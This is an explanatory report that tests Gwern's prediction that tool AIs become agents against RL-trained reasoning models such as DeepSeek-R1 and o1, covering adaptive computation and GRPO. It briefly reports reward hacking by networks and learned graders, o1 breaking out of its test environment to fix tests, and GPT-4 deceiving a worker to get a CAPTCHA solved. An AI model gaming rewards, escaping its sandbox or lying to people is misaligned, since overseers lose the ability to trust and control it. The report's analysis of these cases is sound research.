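# Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning as a test of the prediction that AI tools become agents

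## The prediction that AI tools turn into agents, and the four claims it makes here

A tool AI computes an answer and displays it, leaving all action to people. An agent AI selects actions and carries them out itself in pursuit of an objective. Some people who worry about very capable AI have proposed that developers build only tools, since a system that cannot act has fewer ways to do harm. Gwern Branwen (2016) argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an online essay with many later revisions, that such a restriction would not hold. Branwen's tool-to-agent prediction is that competition pushes tool AIs to become agent AIs, because agency makes them more useful and, less obviously, better at answering questions.

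Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, offer a way to test the prediction. A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought, meaning text for its own use, before it answers. Developers produce these models with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and the resulting models try an approach, abandon it, start again and check their work. A reasoning model that only returns an answer is a tool by the definition above. But it has considerable control over how it reaches that answer, and Gwern's essay implies that such control should make it a better answerer and a better product. Reasoning models have done well on both counts. Whether their success confirms the prediction depends on exactly what was predicted.

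### Google Maps and the two instructions

The distinction between tools and agents goes back to Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend that institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that its staff seemed to neglect this distinction. His example of a tool was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice.

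Karnofsky reduced the distinction to two short programs. A tool calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data, and then summarises the calculation for the user. An agent performs the same calculation and then executes the action. He thought programmers could separate the two steps in most software and leave out the execution, a claim that matters later for whether a reasoning model is still a tool. People could also control data collection, with the tool only suggesting it when more data would help. He expected a general AI in tool mode to be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than the same AI in agent mode. LessWrong's *Tool AI*, a reference entry on the forum where he posted, adds that a tool has no goal-seeking behaviour of its own.

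Gwern doubts that even Google Maps fits the description. Google presumably runs constant experiments on its users to increase traffic, the users' driving changes the roads, and data from the roads go back into the software. Taken as a whole, this is a system with a reward and a set of actions. The point is fair, though it applies more to Google's whole operation than to the program that ranks routes.

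For Karnofsky, tools and agents differ only in the second instruction. The economic argument in Gwern's essay is about that instruction. In the argument about intelligence, Gwern disputes that the first instruction is the same for both, because he thinks a program that may only calculate will calculate worse than one that can act while it calculates.

### The economic argument

A process that waits for people is slow. Gwern explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes a share $p$ of the total time, making that step infinitely fast speeds up the whole process by a factor of at most $1/(1-p)$. Suppose a firm trades shares by algorithm, and a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision. Improving the algorithm can then at most double the firm's trading speed. If the algorithm accounts for only a tenth of the delay, making it infinitely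 fast speeds up trading by about 11%. So the better the AI becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person, possibly even if the resulting system is worse in other respects.

The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where a human and a chess program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, even mouse slips, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution had shrunk to preparing openings.

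Customers also want the result. People who ask for directions want to be at their destination, and would happily skip the driving. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the same reason in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It*: laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because users want that. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) instead describes advanced AI as a collection of services, and Gwern lists it as an argument that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Gwern also allows that regulation, or fear of rare disasters, may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but the claim is that the pressure to adopt them will continue.

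The "want" in the title is a figure of speech, because buyers and developers prefer the agent and the tool needs no desires. A LessWrong post with a similar title, *Tools want to become agents*, makes a different argument. When someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with their resources, the AI is itself one of the most powerful of those resources, so the best plan may use the AI as an agent.

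The economic argument doesn't imply that agents give better answers. An agent could choose slightly worse routes than Google Maps and still outcompete it, because the agent also drives the car.

### The argument about intelligence

The second argument is easiest to understand through an example from statistics. A medical trial with a fixed size enrols all its patients before anyone looks at the result. In a sequential trial, researchers look at the data as they come in and stop when the answer is clear, often after enrolling a fraction of the patients. Both trials answer the same question, and neither treats anyone outside the study. The sequential trial usually needs fewer patients because the researchers can decide when to stop. Gwern collects other cases of this kind, including one from queueing theory. A customer who looks at two random queues and joins the shorter one does far better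 than a customer who joins a single queue at random, but looking at a third or fourth queue adds little.

The proposed explanation is that some problems benefit more than others from extra computation. Most of the points a classifier sorts lie far from any boundary between categories, and extra computation on them changes nothing. A few lie close to a boundary and benefit greatly from it. Spreading computation evenly therefore wastes most of it, and a system that can choose where to direct its computation can avoid that waste.

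Gwern then lists the levels at which a neural network, or the process that produces one, can make such choices.

| Level | What the system selects | Example in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one computation | Which parts of the input to process, what to keep in memory, which outside resources to consult, how long to continue | Attention in translation models |
| Training | The size of each adjustment, and which stored examples to learn from next | Extra practice on hard examples |
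| Data | Which new data to request | A classifier with 99 dog photos per cat photo asks for more cats |
| Design | The number of layers, their width and other settings | Automated search for network architectures |
| The environment | Which moves or experiments to try | The Go program AlphaGo, which went from professional to superhuman strength by playing itself |

The first row is the one relevant to reasoning models, and it covers several techniques. Attention lets a network focus its computation on the relevant parts of an input, such as a particular word in a sentence it is translating. Gates in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a state forward, control which intermediate results are kept. Some designs add a memory that the network can read and write as it works, and others let it query an external source. A network can also vary how long it computes.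 Finally, developers can treat the output as a series of actions and reward it as a whole, which makes sense when quality depends on the entire translation or program rather than on any one word. Developers later did something similar with reasoning models.

The list is perhaps too broad, because it counts attention as an action. Every modern language model uses attention, even a base model, which has only learned to predict text. By that standard, the tool AIs of 2020 were already agents and the prediction had already come true. A useful test needs a narrower definition. From here on, "agency over computation" means a system's learned control over how long it computes, what it computes on, and when it stops, retries or checks its work.

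### Adaptive computation

Control over the amount of computation is the simplest case. In an invented example, a route planner receives ten requests. Nine are trips across town that need 2 units of computation each, and the tenth crosses a continent and needs 22. A planner that spends a fixed 4 units on every request uses 40 units and gets the long trip wrong. A planner that stops when it has a good route also uses 40 units, but gets all ten right. To match it, the fixed planner would need 22 units per request, or 220 in total. The adaptive planner's whole advantage comes from its ability to detect when it has finished, which the fixed planner lacks.

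Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a network of this type, which is first in Gwern's list of examples. Graves, then at Google DeepMind, also explained the idea using the effort of finding a route between two cities. His network can process the same input several times before it gives an output. After each pass, a halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. Its output is an average of the outputs from all the passes, weighted by the halting numbers, except that the last pass gets whatever weight remains.

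Left alone, such a network computes for as long as it can, because another pass rarely hurts. Graves therefore added a price to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\hat{L} = L + \tau P$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary prediction error, $P$ measures the number of passes and $\tau$ is the penalty per pass. Someone has to set $\tau$ by hand, and the network's behaviour is quite sensitive to it. Gwern asks how to set it in a footnote, and the question comes up again with reasoning models. Graves also found that networks could exploit a different measure of time. When he penalized the expected stopping time instead of the total, networks learned to put almost all the stopping probability on the first pass, continue for many more, and inflate the later results so that these still dominated the average. This kept the penalty low even though the computation was long.

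The method helped on some tasks and made little difference on others. One task was to report whether a vector of 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. A network limited to one pass over the input got almost 40% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. When the network could choose how many passes to make, and the penalty for each pass was low enough, the average error fell below 5%. The gains were small on predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, although the network did make more passes at the harder places, such as the start of a new word.

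### The superset proof

Gwern calls the formal version of the intelligence argument a "trivial proof". It runs as follows.

1. Giving an answer is itself an action, so whatever a tool AI can do, an agent AI can do as well. The agent's possible behaviours include all of the tool's.
2. An agent can therefore turn itself into a tool, by taking no actions except communication.
3. Where other actions do not help, the agent does this and performs as well as the tool.
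4. Where other actions do help, the agent takes them and performs better.
5. So an agent always matches or exceeds a tool.

Write $T$ for the set of behaviours open to the tool, $A$ for the larger set open to the agent, and $V$ for how well a behaviour does. The conclusion is then

$$\max_{\pi \in A} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in T} V(\pi),$$

which holds for any set and any subset of it. Nobody can reasonably dispute this line. What it compares, though, is the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and developers have neither. They have whatever their training found.

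Gwern sees this and attaches two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting in environments where action is useless. And where action is useful, it needs a long enough horizon for the eventual gains to pay for the exploration that finds them. Both conditions are about learning. If $s_A$ is the amount by which a trained agent falls short of the best agent, and $s_T$ the same for the tool, then the trained agent's lead is

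$$\bigl(V^*_A - V^*_T\bigr) - \bigl(s_A - s_T\bigr),$$

where the stars mark the best possible performance. The proof guarantees that the first bracket is not negative. It is silent on the second, and there are ordinary reasons to expect $s_A$ to be the larger shortfall, since the agent has more behaviours to search through and must learn when to use them.

In an early experiment, *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation*, Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel (2016) added Graves's mechanism to a model that draws inferences in several steps. It performed slightly better than a similar model without the mechanism, but they reported that learning the correct number of steps is difficult.

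The proof has another gap, which Gwern partly concedes. It shows only that agents are at least as intelligent as tools, so a reader can accept every step and still believe that the two are equally intelligent, if the extra actions never help with pure questions. Gwern responds with the evidence from all the levels in the table, but acknowledges that agents are harder to build, may need more data, and can require much more computation to train. Gwern bets that these drawbacks will matter less as hardware and datasets grow.

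### Four claims to test

Four claims, in this report's wording, capture most of what the essay's argument about intelligence commits its defenders to. Gwern wrote the essay before reasoning models existed, so it doesn't list predictions about them. The later sections test each claim against the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026.

1. A system that chooses its computation beats one that does not, at equal cost.
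2. The choosing causes the gain.
3. Systems learn to choose through reinforcement learning.
4. Competition spreads such systems for that reason.

The first claim is nearly explicit in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, where Gwern predicts that image-recognition networks with adaptive computation will be faster, for a given accuracy, than networks with a fixed number of steps. The condition "at equal cost" is essential, because a system that thinks for longer will often do better whether or not it chose to. Evidence from before reasoning models is encouraging but patchy. *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning* (Eyzaguirre and Soto, 2020) made an existing model for answering questions about images adaptive. The adaptive model needed significantly fewer steps for similar accuracy, and with a higher maximum number of steps it beat the best fixed-step version. Choosing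 also takes computation, but the amount can be small. In *BlockDrop* (2017), a small second network selects which parts of a large image classifier to run on each picture, sometimes as few as 3 blocks out of 54, and uses under 5% of the computation of the full classifier.

The second claim is about what causes a gain, so it can be false even when the gain is real. In *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018) used two of Graves's tasks to test whether the gain from his method came from the extra passes or from letting the network choose how many to make. They built a network with no halting unit that makes the same number of passes over every input. On the task with the 64 numbers, a network with two fixed passes reached 98% accuracy after 22,000 training steps. The best adaptive network took 53,000 steps, though it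 used slightly fewer passes (1.81 on average). On the task of adding up a list of numbers, three fixed passes were enough, while the adaptive network that used the fewest passes used about five.

So the adaptive network had beaten the single-pass network because it computed more, and choosing how much to compute contributed little or nothing. Choosing could still help on other tasks, because a few fixed passes could solve both tasks in this experiment, which left little computation to save. The fixed number also had to change between tasks. Two passes failed on addition, so a person had to choose the number in advance. Still, the experiment shows that when a reasoning model beats an ordinary one, the difference may come from extra computation rather than agency. Training may also improve each step of the work, which the experiment did not test. A model could then win with the same amount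 of computation without making better choices about when to continue or stop.

The third claim is that RL is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but, in Gwern's words, the "least bad way to learn how to control something complex", including computation. Graves, however, used ordinary gradient descent rather than RL to train the halting decision. He made the decision a smooth quantity so that gradient descent could adjust it, because randomly sampling many decisions in a row adds noise that quickly accumulates. By 2020 both approaches were in use. *MEMO* (2020), which describes a network with an external memory, briefly surveys methods for learning how many steps to compute, including REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm. Gwern also allows that designers can sometimes train memory access by gradient descent. The claim to test is that RL teaches a language model to manage its thinking,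 rather than drawing out a skill the model had already learned from text.

The last three words of the fourth claim are necessary because the economic argument gives companies a reason to adopt agents even if their answers are no better: agents can finish a job without waiting for a person. Agents could therefore take over the market even if the argument about intelligence were false. Sales of reasoning models support the argument about intelligence only to the extent that customers are paying for better answers, and that those answers are better because the model controls its own computation.

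## How reinforcement learning trains a model to manage its own thinking

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Each new token takes one pass through the network, and a pass takes about the same amount of computation whether the question is easy or hard. A model that has to answer immediately therefore gets only a few passes. If it writes a chain of thought first, it gets hundreds or thousands more, and each pass can use the text produced by earlier ones, so the text also serves as memory. Graves's network also gained computation from repeated passes, but on a smaller scale.

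Even before language models were trained to reason step by step, prompting them to do it could help. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, reports that asking GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to explain its reasoning step by step dramatically improved its answers. But prompting gives little control over how much a model computes, and chat models tended to hallucinate or fall into loops when they wrote at length.

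### Why a token counts as an action

A commenter on that post described how text can supply the situations, actions and rewards that RL needs. The situation is the text so far. An action adds text to the end and doesn't have to change anything outside the text. The reward comes when the model stops, and is based on an automatic check of the result, such as a test of its code.

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes 398, when the answer is 408. It might continue with "So the answer is 398" or with "Wait". In this invented example, a base model writes "Wait" 2% of the time, and half of those times it rechecks the multiplication and finds the mistake. "Wait" is an ordinary token, so training that changes its probability can change how often the model checks its work. Training can also change how often the model writes "Alternatively", which begins another approach, and when it writes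 the marker that ends its thinking, which amounts to a decision to stop. A language model can therefore exercise agency over computation, as defined earlier, through the tokens it already writes, without special machinery such as the halting unit Graves built.

### A reward that a program can check

RL for earlier chatbots rewarded text that people preferred, which is subjective. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* explains that maths and code suit RL better because their answers can be right or wrong. An automatic check of the final answer provides a verifiable reward.

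The most detailed public account of such training is *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. For a maths problem, the model must give its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program can compare it with the reference answer. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. For a programming problem, a program runs the model's code on a set of test cases. A second reward, with the same weight, goes to attempts that put their reasoning between two markers, which separate it from the answer.

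According to the preprint of the same paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained the model on about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 competitive programming questions, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

The check doesn't cover the reasoning, so a model that reasons badly but guesses correctly gets the full reward. On a question with four options, a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time. DeepSeek didn't use a second neural network to grade the reasoning because its researchers had found that such graders are prone to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward instead of doing the task. When they used a learned grader of helpfulness, for example, the reward went up while the model's performance in programming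 contests went down.

### One round of training

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). With the settings DeepSeek later used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its first reasoning model, one round of training goes as follows.

1. Take 32 questions from the training set.
2. Let the model write 16 attempts at each. Because the program samples tokens at random, the attempts differ.
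3. Check the final answers and give each attempt its reward.
4. Compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same question.
5. Adjust the network so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely, and the tokens in below-average attempts become less likely.

The next round uses the adjusted model. DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts.

The comparison in step 4 gives each attempt a number called its advantage. If there are $G$ attempts at a question and attempt $i$ earned reward $r_i$, the advantage is

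$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the rewards for that question and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. Take four attempts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, -1, -1, +1. This uses the form of the standard deviation that divides by the number of attempts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out. Dividing by one fewer, as statisticians often do, would give about ±0.87.

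The division matters more when successes are rare. If only 1 of 16 attempts is correct, it gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure gets about -0.26, so the one success has a large effect on the model. When all the attempts are correct, or all are wrong, the spread is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Implementations prevent this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), and every advantage is then zero. The model therefore learns only from questions it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

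An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network of similar size to predict, at each point in an attempt, how much reward the model will eventually get. This prediction is hard when the reward comes only at the end. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that long chains of thought make it harder, because the model may later contradict what it wrote earlier. GRPO avoids the second network by using the group's average reward.

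The method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes. In the multiplication example, if the model writes "Wait", corrects 398 to 408 and answers correctly, training raises the probability of both "Wait" and the wrong number before it. Training favors the useful token only over many attempts. The wrong number appears in failures as well as successes, while "Wait" appears more often in successes, so on balance the probability of "Wait" rises.

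### The clipped objective

Step 5 needs a rule for how far to move the probabilities. DeepSeek generated attempts in batches of 8,192 and used each batch for 16 updates, so the model being adjusted was usually a little newer than the model that wrote the attempts. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability that the new model gives to token $t$ of attempt $i$, divided by the probability the old model gave it. A clip function holds this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and $c_{i,t}$ is the result. Each token then gets a score,

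$$g_{i,t} = \min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ c_{i,t}A_i\bigr) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

and GRPO maximises the average score:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t} g_{i,t}\right].$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over questions. The objective gives credit for making tokens from good attempts more likely and tokens from bad attempts less likely, but the clip function stops further credit once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio. If the old model wrote "Wait" with probability 2% and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a good attempt gives no further credit once the probability reaches 2.4%. "Wait" would need 18 successive increases of that proportion to pass 50%. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first RL stage for its later model, DeepSeek-R1, which would raise the limit in this example to 22%. Guo and colleagues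 report that a low limit cut off the learning signal for many tokens and made the model worse, while a high one could make training unstable.

The last term in the score, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a small penalty and replaced the reference copy every 400 rounds, which let the model change a great deal over training. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, so a longer response accumulates a larger penalty, which may keep the model from learning to think for longer. GRPO applies the penalty outside the reward.

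Although the objective has no term for length, the factor $1/n_i$ also affects length because it gives each attempt the same total weight however long it is. A wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth as much discouragement per token as one of 1,000 tokens.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied this procedure directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Developers usually train a base model on example answers before RL, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues skipped it because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. They prompted the model to think first and then answer, but gave it no advice on how to think.

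They tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. At the start of training, the model solved 15.6% of the problems in a single attempt. By the end it solved 77.9%, or 86.7% when it made several attempts and the researchers took the most common answer. Accuracy improved most on harder problems. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems graded by difficulty from 1 to 5, accuracy at level 5 rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy at the easier levels reached 90% to 95% early on and stayed there.

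Responses grew throughout training to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The model also questioned its own work more. Three experts picked ten words that indicate reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold, though longer responses probably explain part of the increase. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between rounds 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after round 8,000. In an example that the researchers call an "aha moment", an intermediate version of the model is solving an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides, expands the result into a fourth-degree equation, then writes "Wait" and starts again from the original equation.

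No one wrote a rule telling R1-Zero to revisit earlier steps or how long to think, and the researchers attribute its longer thinking entirely to the model's own adaptation during training. But their methods section reports that they doubled the maximum length of an attempt at round 8,200, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and that accuracy and response length both jumped as a result. The model's use of "wait" surged at about the same time. So RL lengthened the model's thinking, but within a limit that people set.

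A comparison with the earlier *DeepSeekMath* experiment suggests the same thing. That experiment also used GRPO, but on a much smaller model, with a learned grader and a maximum of 1,024 tokens per attempt. Accuracy on MATH rose only from 46.8% to 51.7%. The two experiments differed in too many ways to say which difference mattered most, but a model that must finish within 1,024 tokens has little room to abandon an approach and try another.

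R1-Zero's base model also matters. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which *DeepSeek-R1* reports included much worked mathematics and code, as well as many web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers think this training let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones. This evidence doesn't show whether RL taught R1-Zero to check its work or made it do more often what the base model already did occasionally.

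### The full R1 recipe

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, wrote reasoning that was hard to read, and followed instructions poorly. Four further stages of training fixed these problems in DeepSeek-R1.

The first stage was imitation. DeepSeek had R1-Zero write solutions to thousands of problems and kept the readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on them. In the second stage, RL with verifiable rewards resumed, with an extra reward for staying in one language. In the third, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the model and about 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned on both sets. The final RL stage added rewards from learned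 graders of helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 rounds, because using them for longer led to reward hacking. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), such rewards were feasible only because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. IF-Eval measures whether a model follows formatting instructions, and Codeforces is a programming competition site that rates contestants.

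| Model | Training just completed | AIME 2024, one attempt | IF-Eval | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only, from the base model | 77.9% | 46.6% | 1,444 |
| R1 Dev1 | Imitation of the rewritten solutions | 59.0% | 71.7% | 1,534 |
| R1 Dev2 | First RL stage | 74.0% | 72.0% | 1,687 |
| R1 Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 1,746 |
| R1 | Second RL stage | 79.8% | 83.3% | 2,029 |

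Imitating a few thousand examples was enough to bring a base model to 59% on AIME, though the examples came from a model trained by RL. The next RL stage added 15 points, and a second round of imitation added 4 more with no new reward. R1 didn't beat R1-Zero on every test, since R1-Zero solved 88.1% of the problems on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad and R1 solved 78.8%.

DeepSeek filtered its training data to remove text that overlapped with the test questions, but concedes that this would miss paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a cleaner test because its problems are newer. R1 solved 75% of them and OpenAI's o1 solved 80%. DeepSeek estimated that the RL and data for R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000, on top of the cost of the base model.

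R1's training recipe makes it weaker evidence than R1-Zero that RL alone produces this behaviour. For the first stage, DeepSeek preferred example solutions that included reflection and verification, so R1 partly learned to reflect by copying them. DeepSeek also chose a first-person style because users find it more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects DeepSeek's engineering and shouldn't lead users to trust the model too much.

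### Distilled models

DeepSeek then used the same 800,000 samples to train six smaller models by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of another. Four started from versions of Qwen2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and two from versions of Meta's Llama 3. They range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3-Base. The distillation used no RL. The six models were trained on the samples two or three times over, learning to predict the next token as a base model does. Guo and colleagues report that the six reason better than the ordinary chat versions of the same models.

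Distilled models complicate the claim that systems learn to choose their computation through RL. A distilled model learns to write long chains of thought, reflect and stop by imitating samples. It also learns from them how much to write. The maths samples average about 6,100 tokens and the general ones about 1,400, so a model could learn to write more for maths without any experience of which questions need it. RL was still necessary to produce the original samples, but once one developer has made them, others can copy the behaviour without repeating that training.

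### Thinking time usually costs nothing

Graves penalized his network for each pass, but R1-Zero's reward includes no penalty for longer attempts. If two attempts at a question are both correct, and one takes 500 tokens and the other 15,000, they receive the same advantage. On questions the model always gets right, every advantage is zero, so it doesn't learn to be brief there either. Training mostly makes stopping early less likely, because attempts that stop early on hard questions fail more often. The main limit on length is the maximum allowed, since an attempt that runs out of room before giving an answer earns no accuracy reward.

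Even so, R1 uses more thinking tokens on harder problems. On mathematics competition problems from 2024, it solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on the easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. DeepSeek describes this as dynamic allocation of computation, and it resembles the behaviour in the route-planner example. R1 also answers "1+1=?" in under 100 tokens, but it may simply have learned to be brief on very easy questions from the first-stage training examples, where DeepSeek had included short model answers to sums such as 5+4.

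DeepSeek admits that R1 still overthinks simple questions, and suggests that taking the token budget into account during training might widen the gap between how much it thinks about easy and hard ones. Developers can also add a length penalty to the reward, much as Graves did with $\tau$, but DeepSeek's published recipe doesn't include one.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, four months before the DeepSeek preprint. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the model, reported that a large-scale RL algorithm taught o1 to think productively using its chain of thought. According to OpenAI, the model learned to recognise its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one was failing. Its accuracy on AIME rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used, both for RL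 and for thinking.

OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME in three ways and compared it with GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time. It released o1-preview, an early version of o1, the day it published the results.

| Method | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74% |
| Most common answer among 64 samples | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83% |
| Best of 1,000 samples, re-ranked by a learned scoring function | – | – | 93% |

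Only the 74% result measures how well o1 manages its own thinking, because the model decided within a single chain of thought what to try and when to stop. The gains of 9 and 19 points over that result came from outside the chain of thought, where OpenAI chose how many samples to draw and a vote or a separate scoring function picked the answer. Outside selection also raised OpenAI's score at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points when a selection procedure chose which 50 attempts to submit for each problem. Submitting at random would have scored 156.

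OpenAI didn't specify the algorithm, the reward, the training data or the base model in the announcement. It also chose to show users a summary written by the model instead of the raw chain of thought. Its reasons included user experience and competitive advantage. It also wanted to monitor the model's thinking for signs of manipulation, which requires leaving that thinking unaltered, and it did not want users to see the unaltered version.

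Outsiders therefore had to guess, and *o1 a technical primer* considered four possibilities. OpenAI might have generated many attempts and trained on the successful ones, rewarded individual steps of reasoning, used a search procedure to guide the model while it wrote, or trained the model on chains of thought built to contain mistakes followed by corrections. Gwern had suggested a version of the last method, which adds a phrase such as "wait, that's wrong" to a wrong solution and continues until a correct one appears. If OpenAI had done this, o1 would have learned to backtrack by imitation, and its backtracking would be weak support for the argument in Gwern's essay.

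The post called this unlikely, citing Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who said that the team had been discussing how to get o1 to do such things when the model started doing them by itself. A commenter cautioned that announcements are marketing and that their wording might be loose enough to cover any language model. DeepSeek supplied better evidence in January 2025 with R1-Zero, where a simple check of the final answer was enough for backtracking to become common. That makes Brown's account more believable, though it doesn't establish what OpenAI did.

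### Training since R1

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who calls DeepSeek's model "quite influential" and links most RL work on language models in 2025 to it. Leading developers have generally published less about their training than DeepSeek did, so changes in training are easiest to follow in research papers.

*AgentMath* (2025) loosens the limits on how far training can move the model. It drops the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, to encourage exploration, and raises the upper limit in the clip function so that rare tokens can become common faster. In the multiplication example, a tight limit held one such token, "Wait", to 2.4%.

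Another change lets the model use tools as well as write text. R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, and it had received little RL on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. DeepSeek expected to address both limitations in its next version. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies the algorithm to mathematical reasoning in which the model calls outside tools as it works. The formula for the advantage is unchanged. If attempts that call a tool at a certain point succeed more often, the call becomes more likely, just as "Wait" does.

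## The view that reasoning models bear the prediction out

Reasoning models made Gwern's claim that "every sufficiently hard problem becomes a reinforcement learning problem" look prescient. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, writes in *The promise of reasoning models* that the most obvious lesson of these models is that reinforcement learning (RL) works well at improving language models. Before then, RL's clear successes had been in simple simulated environments such as Go and StarCraft II.

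The case for the tool-to-agent prediction includes the further claims that RL worked because it gave models control over their own computation, and that developers then extended this control to search engines and code because doing so improved the models again. Several writers, most of them discussing agents in general, have made parts of this argument, but none of those below makes all of it.

### Who has made the case

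*AGI isn't just a technology*, a LessWrong post from before o1, endorses Gwern's essay by name. It calls it implausible that people will collectively stop short of building fully agentic AI, because "Agents are desirable because they can actually do things". This repeats the economic argument, which concerns agents in general. A model that reasons for an hour and then outputs a number is not acting in this sense.

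Yudkowsky and Soares also write about agents in general. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that as developers train AIs to be more effective, "they tend to get more driven, and will tend to behave ...". They mention only one episode involving o1, in which it broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Gwern argues that people who want capability will choose agency because it makes a system more capable, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for capability produces agency whether or not anyone wants it.

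Reasoning models could fit both accounts. But another of their examples is GPT-4, which told a human worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out. GPT-4 came out well before the first reasoning models, so this kind of initiative doesn't require a model that has learned to manage its own thinking.

Lin Junyang, who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models and has since left the company, comes closest to making the case about reasoning models themselves. *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* (2026) treats o1 and R1 as the first phase of a longer change, in which models learned to think for longer before answering. In the next phase, which Lin calls agentic thinking, a model thinks in order to act. It decides when to stop thinking and act, picks a tool, and revises its plan when the result comes back. Lin expects this to become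 the dominant form of thinking, and perhaps to replace much of the long, isolated kind. Lin doesn't mention Gwern's essay but reaches a roughly similar conclusion.

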